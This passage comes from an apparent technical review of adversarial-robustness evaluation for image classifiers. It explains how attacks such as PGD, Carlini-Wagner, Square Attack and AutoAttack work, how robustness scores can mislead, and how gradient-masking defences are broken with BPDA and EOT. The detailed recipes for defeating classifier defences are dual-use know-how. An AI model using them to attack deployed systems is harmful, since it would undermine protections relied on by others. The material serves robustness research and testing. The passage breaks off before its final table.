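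On the networks Croce and Hein studied in detail, the loss under PGD with a fixed step size levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than a better search reached. Running PGD for 1,000 steps did not close the gap. This is another reason to distrust a plateau, and it means the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

Testing with a very large budget is another way to check whether an attack works. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. The attack must have failed, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which puts the true robust accuracy far below 70%.

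Some researchers look at the whole path of an attack for more information. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Two versions of the network had adversarial training, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. The study compared them on 3,000 images that each had classified correctly:

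| | Trained at ε = 0.1 | Trained at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2 | 8.4% | 68.2% |
| Similarity of successive gradients at the first step (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The accuracies come from the full test set, with three restarts. The average loss rose similarly for both networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is, because the networks' accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two accuracies are also close, so the comparison does not support that conclusion.

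The gradient result is more convincing. One network's gradients pointed in a steady direction and the other's did not, although the two networks were about equally robust at that budget. A smooth-looking attack path is therefore weak evidence for or against robustness. Durgule kept the step size and number of steps fixed, so the study cannot show how these paths depend on the attack settings.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

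FGSM and PGD look for any failure within a fixed budget. The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The term f is positive as long as some other class beats t. The confidence setting κ determines how far ahead t must be before the attack stops pushing, and at κ = 0 a tie is enough. The constant c balances a small change against a successful one. The L2 version works as follows:

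1. Write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number. The pixel then always lies between 0 and 1, and no clipping is needed.
2. Choose a value of c and minimise the expression over w with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable.
3. If the attack succeeds, try a smaller c. If it fails, try a larger one.
4. Keep the closest adversarial example from all the rounds.

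For an untargeted result, a tester can run the attack once for every wrong class and keep the successful example closest to the original input, or use a faster version that only has to change the model's original prediction.

Model C shows why step 3 is necessary. Here the score s is the correct class's lead over the other class, and κ is 0. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at (0.4, 0.45), where the score is still 0.25, so the attack fails. With c at 0.2 or above, the minimum is at (0.3, 0.4), which is on the decision boundary at an L2 distance of 0.224 from the original. Carlini and Wagner similarly found on MNIST that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes than necessary.

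Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the search for c, with 10,000 steps in each, so a single image and target could take 200,000 gradient computations. Papernot and colleagues suggest fixing c to save time, and the version in ART that Nicolae and colleagues describe stops when c or the number of iterations exceeds a limit. Both shortcuts are reasonable, but a fragile model will pass the test if c is fixed too low or the limits are too tight.

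Using the Carlini-Wagner attack with the wrong norm can also make a vulnerable model pass. At an L∞ budget of 0.18, model C has an adversarial example at (0.32, 0.32). The attack instead returns (0.3, 0.4) because that point is closer in L2, but its first pixel has moved by 0.2. A tester who checks that image against the L∞ budget would reject it and might conclude that the model is robust.

### The loss function

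Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on MNIST. Two of them differed only in whether they compared logits or probabilities. With a randomly chosen target class, the logit version succeeded on every image and the probability version on 44%. With the hardest target for each image, the figures were 100% and 18%. A wrapper can cause a drop in success rate this large by returning probabilities to an attack that expects logits.

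PGD usually uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. This loss equals −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 3 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the model's predictions, but the probability then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input.

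Some published models have logits this large. Croce and Hein attacked one CIFAR-10 model that had 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images. PGD with the cross-entropy loss only reduced accuracy to 78.9%, with all three step sizes. When the loss was the difference between the correct class's logit and the runner-up's, accuracy fell to between 40% and 42%. Dividing the model's logits by a constant also made the cross-entropy attack far more effective, without changing any of the model's answers.

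The gap was largest for a network trained with an alternative to the usual loss. PGD with cross-entropy left it with about 86% accuracy, and PGD with the logit difference left it with less than 2%. Both attacks used the same budget, number of steps and number of restarts.

Cross-entropy sometimes works better than the logit difference. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the logit difference. Running both only doubles the computation, and the combined test counts an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

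### Attacks without gradients

Square Attack, a score-based attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. The L∞ version has five steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding ε or −ε at random to each colour of each stripe.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, set the whole square to the original image plus ε or minus ε, again at random.
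4. Run the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the model's answer is wrong or the queries run out, making the squares smaller over time.

The main setting, apart from the number of queries, is the share of the image that the first squares cover. At 80%, the first squares in a 32-by-32 image are 29 pixels wide. Over 10,000 queries, the algorithm halves their area eight times, so the last squares are two pixels wide. The large squares make quick progress early on before the smaller ones refine the result.

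An attack with less access to the model is not necessarily weaker. Croce and Hein tested four attacks on nine MNIST models. Square Attack, the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy at least as much as the other three on every model.

A decision-based attack has to manage with only the chosen class. Small random changes to the original image are then useless as a guide, because the answer stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and bringing it closer to the original:

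1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original about the same.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong, and otherwise discard it.
4. Shorten the steps if most attempts fail, and lengthen them if most succeed.

On model C, an attacker could start from the black image (0, 0), which scores −1. Moving straight towards (0.5, 0.5) reaches the boundary at about (0.333, 0.333), which is an L2 distance of 0.236 from (0.5, 0.5). Steps along the boundary can then reduce this distance towards the minimum of 0.224.

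Boundary Attack starts from an adversarial image that is usually far outside the perturbation budget. If the attack runs out of queries before it brings the image within that budget, the tester records that the model passed. Sideways steps that are too large have the same effect, because the model classifies most of the new images correctly and the attack discards them.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose these settings. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

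The step size in Auto-PGD starts at 2ε and can only shrink. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either of these is true:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not shrink at that check.

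After halving the step size, the search continues from the best point it has found. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path. If we ignore this smoothing for the one-pixel classifier, steps of 0.8 and 0.4 keep jumping over the errors. After the second halving, a step of 0.2 lands on 0.3 and the attack succeeds.

With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 44.6%, 43.3%, 57.2% and 4.5% on the four models in the step-size comparison. It beat every fixed step size on the first two models, and only steps of 2ε did better on the other two. Across 43 models, it lowered average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best fixed-step version. Changing the loss had a larger effect. The same fixed-step attack lowered average accuracy to 50.4% when it used the logit difference instead of cross-entropy.

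Croce and Hein also introduced a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. Logits of 10, 8 and 3, with the correct class first, give −2/7, and so do logits of 1,000, 800 and 300. Large logits alone therefore do not make this loss ineffective. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four because it also uses the fourth-largest logit.

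The four attacks run in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack), also for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

FAB, which Croce and Hein described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest change, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, but has no constant c to tune. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat and moves towards it. It then tries to bring any adversarial example it has found closer to the original.

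On a model with fixed outputs, the order of the attacks affects the running time but not the score, because one successful attack is enough to count an image as broken. Running the fastest attack first saves time, since the later ones can skip any image it has already broken. An image that no attack breaks takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries.

Using four different attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. These are Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 models at an ε of about 0.031:

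| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Alternative training loss | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the ordinary adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other. On the other networks, relying on a single attack could have given a completely wrong result. FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, while Square Attack turned most of its correct answers into wrong ones.

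AutoAttack still has settings, even though users don't have to choose them. Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on the k-winners-take-all network with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. Accuracy on 500 images was 8.0%, less than half the accuracy under the full AutoAttack. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### From the 2020 re-evaluation to 2026

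Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with fixed outputs, and it gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The original paper for the remaining model had reported 52.81% using a version of PGD with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Accuracy was also lower than reported for all nine entries with random outputs, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

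Some of these gaps are partly due to things other than the attack. Some of the original papers tested only part of the test set. When Croce and Hein could not get a model, they retrained it from the published code, so its weights differed from the original's. The largest drop, from 64.25% to zero on MNIST, was for a retrained model. Among models with their original weights, the largest was from 66.9% to 26.9%. Even so, one set of fixed settings almost always did better than the settings the defences' designers had picked.

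AutoAttack is still a standard test. Habibi and colleagues used a version called AutoAttack-rand in 2026 to evaluate a network that starts from random internal values, so the same image can produce different outputs and gradients. AutoAttack-rand averages 20 gradients at each step to reduce this noise. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their 2020 tests of randomized models because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them.

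Habibi and colleagues' main result was 76.6% accuracy under AutoAttack-rand, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 71.3% for the best earlier defence with random behaviour. They also ran PGD and Square Attack separately and tried the adversarial images from ResNet-50, which left accuracy at only 70.6%. That is below the earlier defence's AutoAttack-rand score, so the ranking of the two defences is uncertain until someone runs the same wider set of attacks on both. Habibi and colleagues warn that their AutoAttack figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

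## What robustness scores measure

A toolkit's raw output is a set of altered images. To compare models, researchers reduce it to a score, most often robust accuracy at a single ε. Other scores use the size of the change needed to make the model misclassify each image. Two reasonable scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders, even if every attack works perfectly.

### Distances, accuracies and curves

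For a test image x, let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model's answer wrong, or zero if the model misclassifies the original image. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. The robustness curve plots that share against ε. It starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed using the whole curve in place of scores at a single ε.

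Suppose a tester tries two models, D and E, on four images and measures changes in units of 1/255. The smallest changes that fool D are 1, 1, 6 and 6, while the smallest change that fools E is 3 for every image.

| Score | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Average smallest change | 3.5 | 3 |

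E looks twice as robust as D at ε = 2 but not robust at all at ε = 4. Their accuracy curves cross at ε = 3, where E's accuracy drops to zero.

The average smallest change equals the area under the curve. Model D's accuracy is 100% for the first unit and 50% for the next five, so its area is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The area doesn't depend on a choice of ε, but an extra unit of distance counts the same on a fragile image as on one that is already hard to attack. D ranks first by this measure, although half of its images fail at a change of one unit.

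A real attack may not find the smallest change, but it returns an image that fools the model, so d(x) cannot be larger than the change it found. Suppose an attack on model D finds changes of 2, 1, 6 and 8. Measured accuracy at ε = 1 is 75%, while true accuracy is 50%. At ε = 4 both are 50%. The measured curve can meet the true curve but never go below it, as long as the tester confirms that each image is within the budget and that the model gets it wrong.

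This guarantee covers only the images tested. A sample of 1,000 images may happen to be easier to attack than the rest, and at 50% accuracy the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The guarantee also does not cover the gap between two models, because both scores may be too high by different unknown amounts. A stronger attack can therefore reverse the ranking.

### More steps at the same ε

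In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a score can fall when only the attack gets stronger. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. They then attacked the same 994 images with 10 steps of PGD and with 200, keeping the L2 budget at 0.25. The scores cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

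Under the longer attack, 17 of the 42 encoders scored at least 20 percentage points lower than under the 10-step attack. ViT-B/16 fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. An encoder's 10-step score did not predict how much it would lose (rank correlation −0.006). The longer attack took 41 GPU-hours for the whole set, compared with about two for the shorter one, which is why broad comparisons often use short attacks.

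The short attack does record something more useful. Huang and colleagues look at the margin, the lead of the correct class's logit over the runner-up's. They calculate

drift = (margin drop from PGD − margin drop from one full step) / L

where L is the drop that the gradient at the original image predicts for the full step. On a linear classifier such as model C, one step is already the best possible attack and drift is zero. High drift means that PGD gained a lot by recomputing the gradient, so a longer attack may gain more.

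Median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. If a laboratory could run the longer attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing by the 10-step score would find five, and choosing at random would find four or five. Testers can use drift to decide which encoders to attack for longer, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy.

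### Curves that cross in practice

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found real models that behave like D and E. They ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. Converted from error rates to accuracy, their L∞ results for four training methods are:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
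|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Adversarial training with a penalty for small margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training goes from first place to last. The networks were not all trained for the same threat model, which may explain some of the reordering, but a reader who saw only one column would not know that the order changes. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results at only one ε.

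Even after testing a few more values of ε, the ranking of two classifiers could still reverse at an untested value. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two lists of ε values with none in common, there exist a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every value in the first list and the other is more robust at every value in the second.

A single standard ε can also distort training. If a method moves each image's nearest error to just beyond that ε, the model gets a high score but may have little robustness to larger perturbations. A robustness curve can reveal this problem. Risse and colleagues found a possible case on MNIST, where the curve of a model trained for ε = 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1.

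Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, also found that the ranking of defences can change with the perturbation budget. TRADES was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. The median smallest change and the accuracy at a fixed ε can also rank defences differently. Under the basic iterative method, a defence that adds random noise had a larger median than a defence with provable guarantees (0.018 compared with 0.016) but lower accuracy at ε = 8/255 (23.5% compared with 34.3%).

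Dong and colleagues recommend a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. This curve would have shown that ViT-B/16's accuracy was still far from its final value after ten steps.

### Comparing the attacks: AttackBench

A measured robustness curve is only as reliable as the attacks used to produce it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. The implementations came from the attacks' inventors and from six libraries, including CleverHans, Foolbox and ART. They were tested on five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

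AttackBench gave each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Limiting queries is fairer than limiting steps, because some attacks use several passes in each step. A wrapper around the model counts the queries and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns the correct class and a gradient of zero so that the attack can make no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, because some implementations return their last image even when an earlier one was better.

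AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack such as PGD ten times to search for the smallest change that succeeds. It doubles ε, the limit on the size of the change, after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a range to search, then narrows that range. The ten runs share a total of 2,000 queries.

The benchmark then scores each attack's whole curve. For every image, it takes the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found, and these distances make up the best known curve. An attack's optimality on one model is

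(a₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a₀ε₀ − area under the best known curve)

where a₀ is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero. If the best known changes for model D are 1, 1, 6 and 6, then a₀ε₀ is 6 and the area under the best curve is 3.5. An attack that finds 2, 2, 6 and 6 has an area of 4, so its optimality is 2/2.5, or 80%. The overall ranking averages this figure across models.

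A drawback of the formula is that ε₀ depends on the single hardest image. If the last image needed a change of 30 instead of 6, the same two mistakes would give the attack an optimality of 97.6%. The score therefore works for comparing attacks on the same model, but an attack that scores 98% on one model may have larger misses than an attack that scores 80% on another.

Among L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a targeted version of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% for any norm, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

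Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than the attacks themselves:

| Attack and test | Implementation | Optimality | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, L1, CIFAR-10 | inventors' code | 90.9% | one random start |
| | ART | about 26% | five random starts |
| Auto-PGD, L∞, ImageNet | inventors' code | 39.1% | cross-entropy loss |
| | AdvLib, an attack library | 97.0% | DLR loss |

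ART's low score partly reflects the rules of the comparison. Five starts use up the queries at one ε, so the attack reaches the query limit before it can try smaller values. In an ordinary test at a single ε with no query limit, the extra starts would help. The ImageNet gap is more worrying because a tester could easily reproduce it by keeping the default loss.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors but describe only three. The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every image. TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool fails on certain labels, and one of Foolbox's L0 attacks runs past the end of an array. They also report a total of 815 experiments, but the runs they list add up to 650.

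An attack can also fail without crashing, which is harder to notice. Foolbox's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack ran on CIFAR-10 in L∞ but fooled the models on only 42.9% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. As in other tests with a very large budget, the low rate points to a failed attack rather than robust models. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), warns against using a library's attacks without validating them first.

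### Attack frontiers and defence frontiers

No single attack finds the smallest change for every image, so it makes sense to combine several. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change directly. One run of such an attack gives a whole curve, while PGD needs a new run for each ε. The paper's attack frontier is the curve made from the smallest change that any attack in the pool finds for each image.

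Running the whole pool of attacks on every new model would take a lot of computation, especially with random restarts and separate runs for different target classes. Scionis and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm to build smaller ensembles. At each stage, the algorithm gives more queries to whichever attack improves average optimality most per extra query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and a tester who starts with the smallest ensemble can extend the same run later.

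They used 17 defended models to build the ensembles and kept 13 others for testing, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. These are the results for the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out defences:

| Norm | Whole curve: matches or beats AutoAttack | AutoAttack's usual ε: matches or beats it | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
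| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest gain was in L2, on an ImageNet model whose measured accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In L∞, the norm that most published defences target, AutoAttack did slightly better at its usual budget, by 0.2 points, or only two images in 1,000.

The whole-curve comparison is less clean than it looks in the figures. AutoAttack gives one accuracy at one ε, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the real curve falls below a line, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. AutoAttack also used fewer queries than the ensemble at its usual ε, averaging at most about 7,000 per image on any held-out model. However, the ensemble's 12,000 queries produce the full curve, and in L2 even its 4,000-query version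 matched or beat AutoAttack's curve on 12 of the 13 defences.

The "frontier" is the best result from a chosen pool of attacks, not the true worst case, so an ensemble with 99% optimality is close only to the best result that pool found. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot properly evaluate a model that hides its gradients, because every attack in it relies on them. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

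If a network is simple enough for an exact solver, the solver's results show how far a pool of attacks falls short. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares a different pool of strong attacks with the solver MIPVerify. The smallest changes the pool found were on average 4.09% larger than the solver's on MNIST and 2.21% larger on CIFAR-10. For 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was less than one brightness step. Good pools can evidently come very close to the solver's results, but these figures cannot be assumed to hold for large networks or for defences that mislead gradient attacks.

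Scionis and colleagues also rank the models. For each image, they find the smallest change that fools each model, and the largest of these changes gives the defence frontier. With only models D and E, the frontier distances are 3, 3, 6 and 6, which average 4.5. A model's score is its own area divided by the frontier's, so D gets 3.5/4.5, or 78%, and E gets 67%. Dividing every area by the same number doesn't change the order, so the models are ranked by their average smallest change. This ranking doesn't require choosing ε, but D comes first even though it fails on half its images at ε = 1.

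The order of leading models can depend on whether they are compared at one perturbation budget or over the whole curve. In L∞ on CIFAR-10, the model labelled C4 has 67.9% accuracy at ε = 8/255 and C6 has 66.7%, but over the whole curve C6 leads by 87.7% to 83.8%. When Scionis and colleagues reranked the models with AutoAttack at different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in L∞. Ranks don't show the size of accuracy differences, so some of these moves may be between models with nearly equal accuracy.

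Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when testing a replacement for an established model. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, since more queries can only lower its curve. This shows that the old model would score higher with the full ensemble, but not that it is truly more robust, because a stronger attack might lower the old model's curve further.

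### What a small-norm score leaves out

A good score in one norm does not reliably predict a good score in another. C6 ranks first of 20 models in L∞ but 16th in L2 and 14th in L1. C8, which its developers trained against L1 attacks, ranks first in L1 and 16th in L∞. A buyer concerned about heavy changes to a few pixels (L1) would therefore choose a different model from one concerned about faint noise across the whole image (L∞).

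*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tests whether changes within the budget leave an image's true class unchanged, using a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. People looked at the 2,629 attacked images the model got wrong, and their answers suggested that 727 were invalid because they had become ambiguous or looked like another class. Removing those images would raise the model's accuracy to about 79.5%. That figure is probably too generous, because the study did not check the attacked images the model got right, and some of those may be invalid too. Still, a perfect score on this benchmark may be neither possible nor desirable.

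An attack can overestimate a model's robustness in the mathematical sense while the benchmark underestimates how often the model gives a sensible answer, and these two errors don't cancel predictably.

A deployed system may also have a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, but robust accuracy doesn't measure its effect. In one comparison in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), all three attacks fooled the classifier every time, but a detector missed only 2% of AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images, compared with 46% of DeepFool's and 47% of Carlini-Wagner's. This is probably because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, while AutoAttack may use all of the allowed perturbation. An attack that measures a classifier very well may therefore be a poor test of a system that also has a detector.

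### What a leaderboard number is still good for

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for defended models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy known from any attack. Every model on a list is tested on the same images (10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet), with the same norm, perturbation budget and standard attack.

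A low score on such a leaderboard is strong evidence that a defence is weak, so leaderboards make weak defences easy to reject. If AutoAttack reduces a model's robust accuracy to 5%, no later test can raise that figure for the same images and perturbation budget. A large gap between the second column and the AutoAttack score shows that AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples for that model.

A high score is a reason to test further, preferably with the norm and budgets that matter for the intended use. A large lead that persists across neighbouring values of ε is the safest to rely on. C4 leads C6 by 12 images in 1,000 at ε = 8/255, but C6 leads at some other values of ε. If testers publish the smallest change found for each image, readers can calculate robust accuracy at whatever ε they need.

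## When a model's design defeats a standard attack

AutoAttack uses the same settings on every model, which works well on ordinary networks. Some models, however, give an attack no useful gradient to follow. The attack then misses adversarial examples that exist within the budget, and the model gets a high score. Researchers call this gradient masking. Training settings alone can cause it, as they did in some of the TRADES runs. A designer can also build it into the model, deliberately or by accident, with as little as one line of code.

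### Multiplying the logits by 100

The classifier from the earlier example gives an image logits of 10, 8 and 3, with the correct class first. If its designer adds a last line of code that multiplies every logit by 100, the model's adversarial examples and true robust accuracy do not change.

PGD with the cross-entropy loss can still give the two models very different scores. The attack computes a pixel's gradient by multiplying, for each logit, how much the loss changes with the logit by how much the logit changes with the pixel, then adding the products. For cross-entropy, the first factor is the class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class. In the original model, the correct class leads by 2 and the runner-up has a probability of 0.12. In the new model, the lead is 200 and the runner-up's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer stores this probability as zero because the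 smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

| | Original model | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 8, 3 | 1,000, 800, 300 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.88 | 1 |
| Change in cross-entropy with each logit | −0.12, 0.12, 0.001 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Change in DLR loss with each logit | −0.10, 0.14, −0.04 | −0.0010, 0.0014, −0.0004 |

When the gradient is zero, adding steps or changing their size makes no difference, and a random restart helps only if it brings the lead below about 100. A factor of 10 would do less harm. The lead would be 20 and the runner-up's entry about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is enough because PGD uses only its sign.

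AutoAttack's scale-invariant DLR loss fixes the test. Its entries in the table are 100 times smaller for the new model, but each logit changes 100 times as fast with the pixels, so the attack gets the same gradient as on the original model and finds the same adversarial examples. The plain difference between the top two logits would also work for PGD, because multiplying a gradient by 100 doesn't change its signs.

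Tramèr and colleagues found a similar accident in a published defence. Its code took the exponential of each output and then the logarithm, which mathematically leaves the output unchanged. But e⁸⁹ is too large to store in 32-bit arithmetic, and the operation made the gradients unstable. The defence no longer worked when they removed this step.

### Steps, randomness and loops

The problem caused by rescaled logits is easy to fix because the gradient is lost only in the loss function. Other designs lose it inside the model, which Athalye and colleagues attribute to operations with no useful derivative, randomness, and long computations in which gradients vanish or explode.

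Rounding, for example, has no useful derivative. If model C first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the image (0.5, 0.5) has no effect on its score, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues fix the attack with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model forwards but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. Rounding barely changes its input, so the simplest substitute is to leave the pixel as it is. The attack then gets model C's ordinary gradient, (2, 1), and darkens both pixels until the image is (0.3, 0.3), where the score is −0.1 and the model's answer is wrong.

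The forward pass has to keep the real operation. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of on/off values. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The BPDA attack, which replaced each on/off switch with a smooth ramp, lowered that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used during training, which left the model unprepared for a stronger one.

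A random model causes a different problem, because each gradient describes only one random draw and the next run uses another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here each tᵢ is one random transformation of the image. One defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off randomly chosen units in the network. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, reduced the model's accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031. Another defence resizes and pads each image by random amounts. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible", but EOT made the model misclassify every image.

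Even the definition of a failure is unclear for a random model. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a failure of the resizing defence only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues studied a random classifier that misclassified unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could fool it at least once by submitting the same image repeatedly. A robustness figure for a random model therefore means little without the number of runs and the rule for counting failures.

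Defences that clean up an image before classifying it often use loops. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, for example, both search for a natural-looking image close to the input. The gradient through the whole search is a product of many factors, so it tends to become extremely small or extremely large. An attacker can avoid needing this gradient by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. Suppose a clean-up step replaces every two-pixel image with the nearest one whose pixels are equal. The attacker writes the image as (z, z) and changes z, so the clean-up has no effect and the attacker doesn't need its gradient. Model C's score is then 3z − 1, and z = 0.3 makes it misclassify the image.

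Against Defense-GAN, this method would reduce accuracy to 0% if the defence's search were perfect. The real search is imprecise and shifts even the images it should leave alone, so Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, with its 45% success rate. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend. These are four of their results, with the accuracy that each defence's designers had reported:

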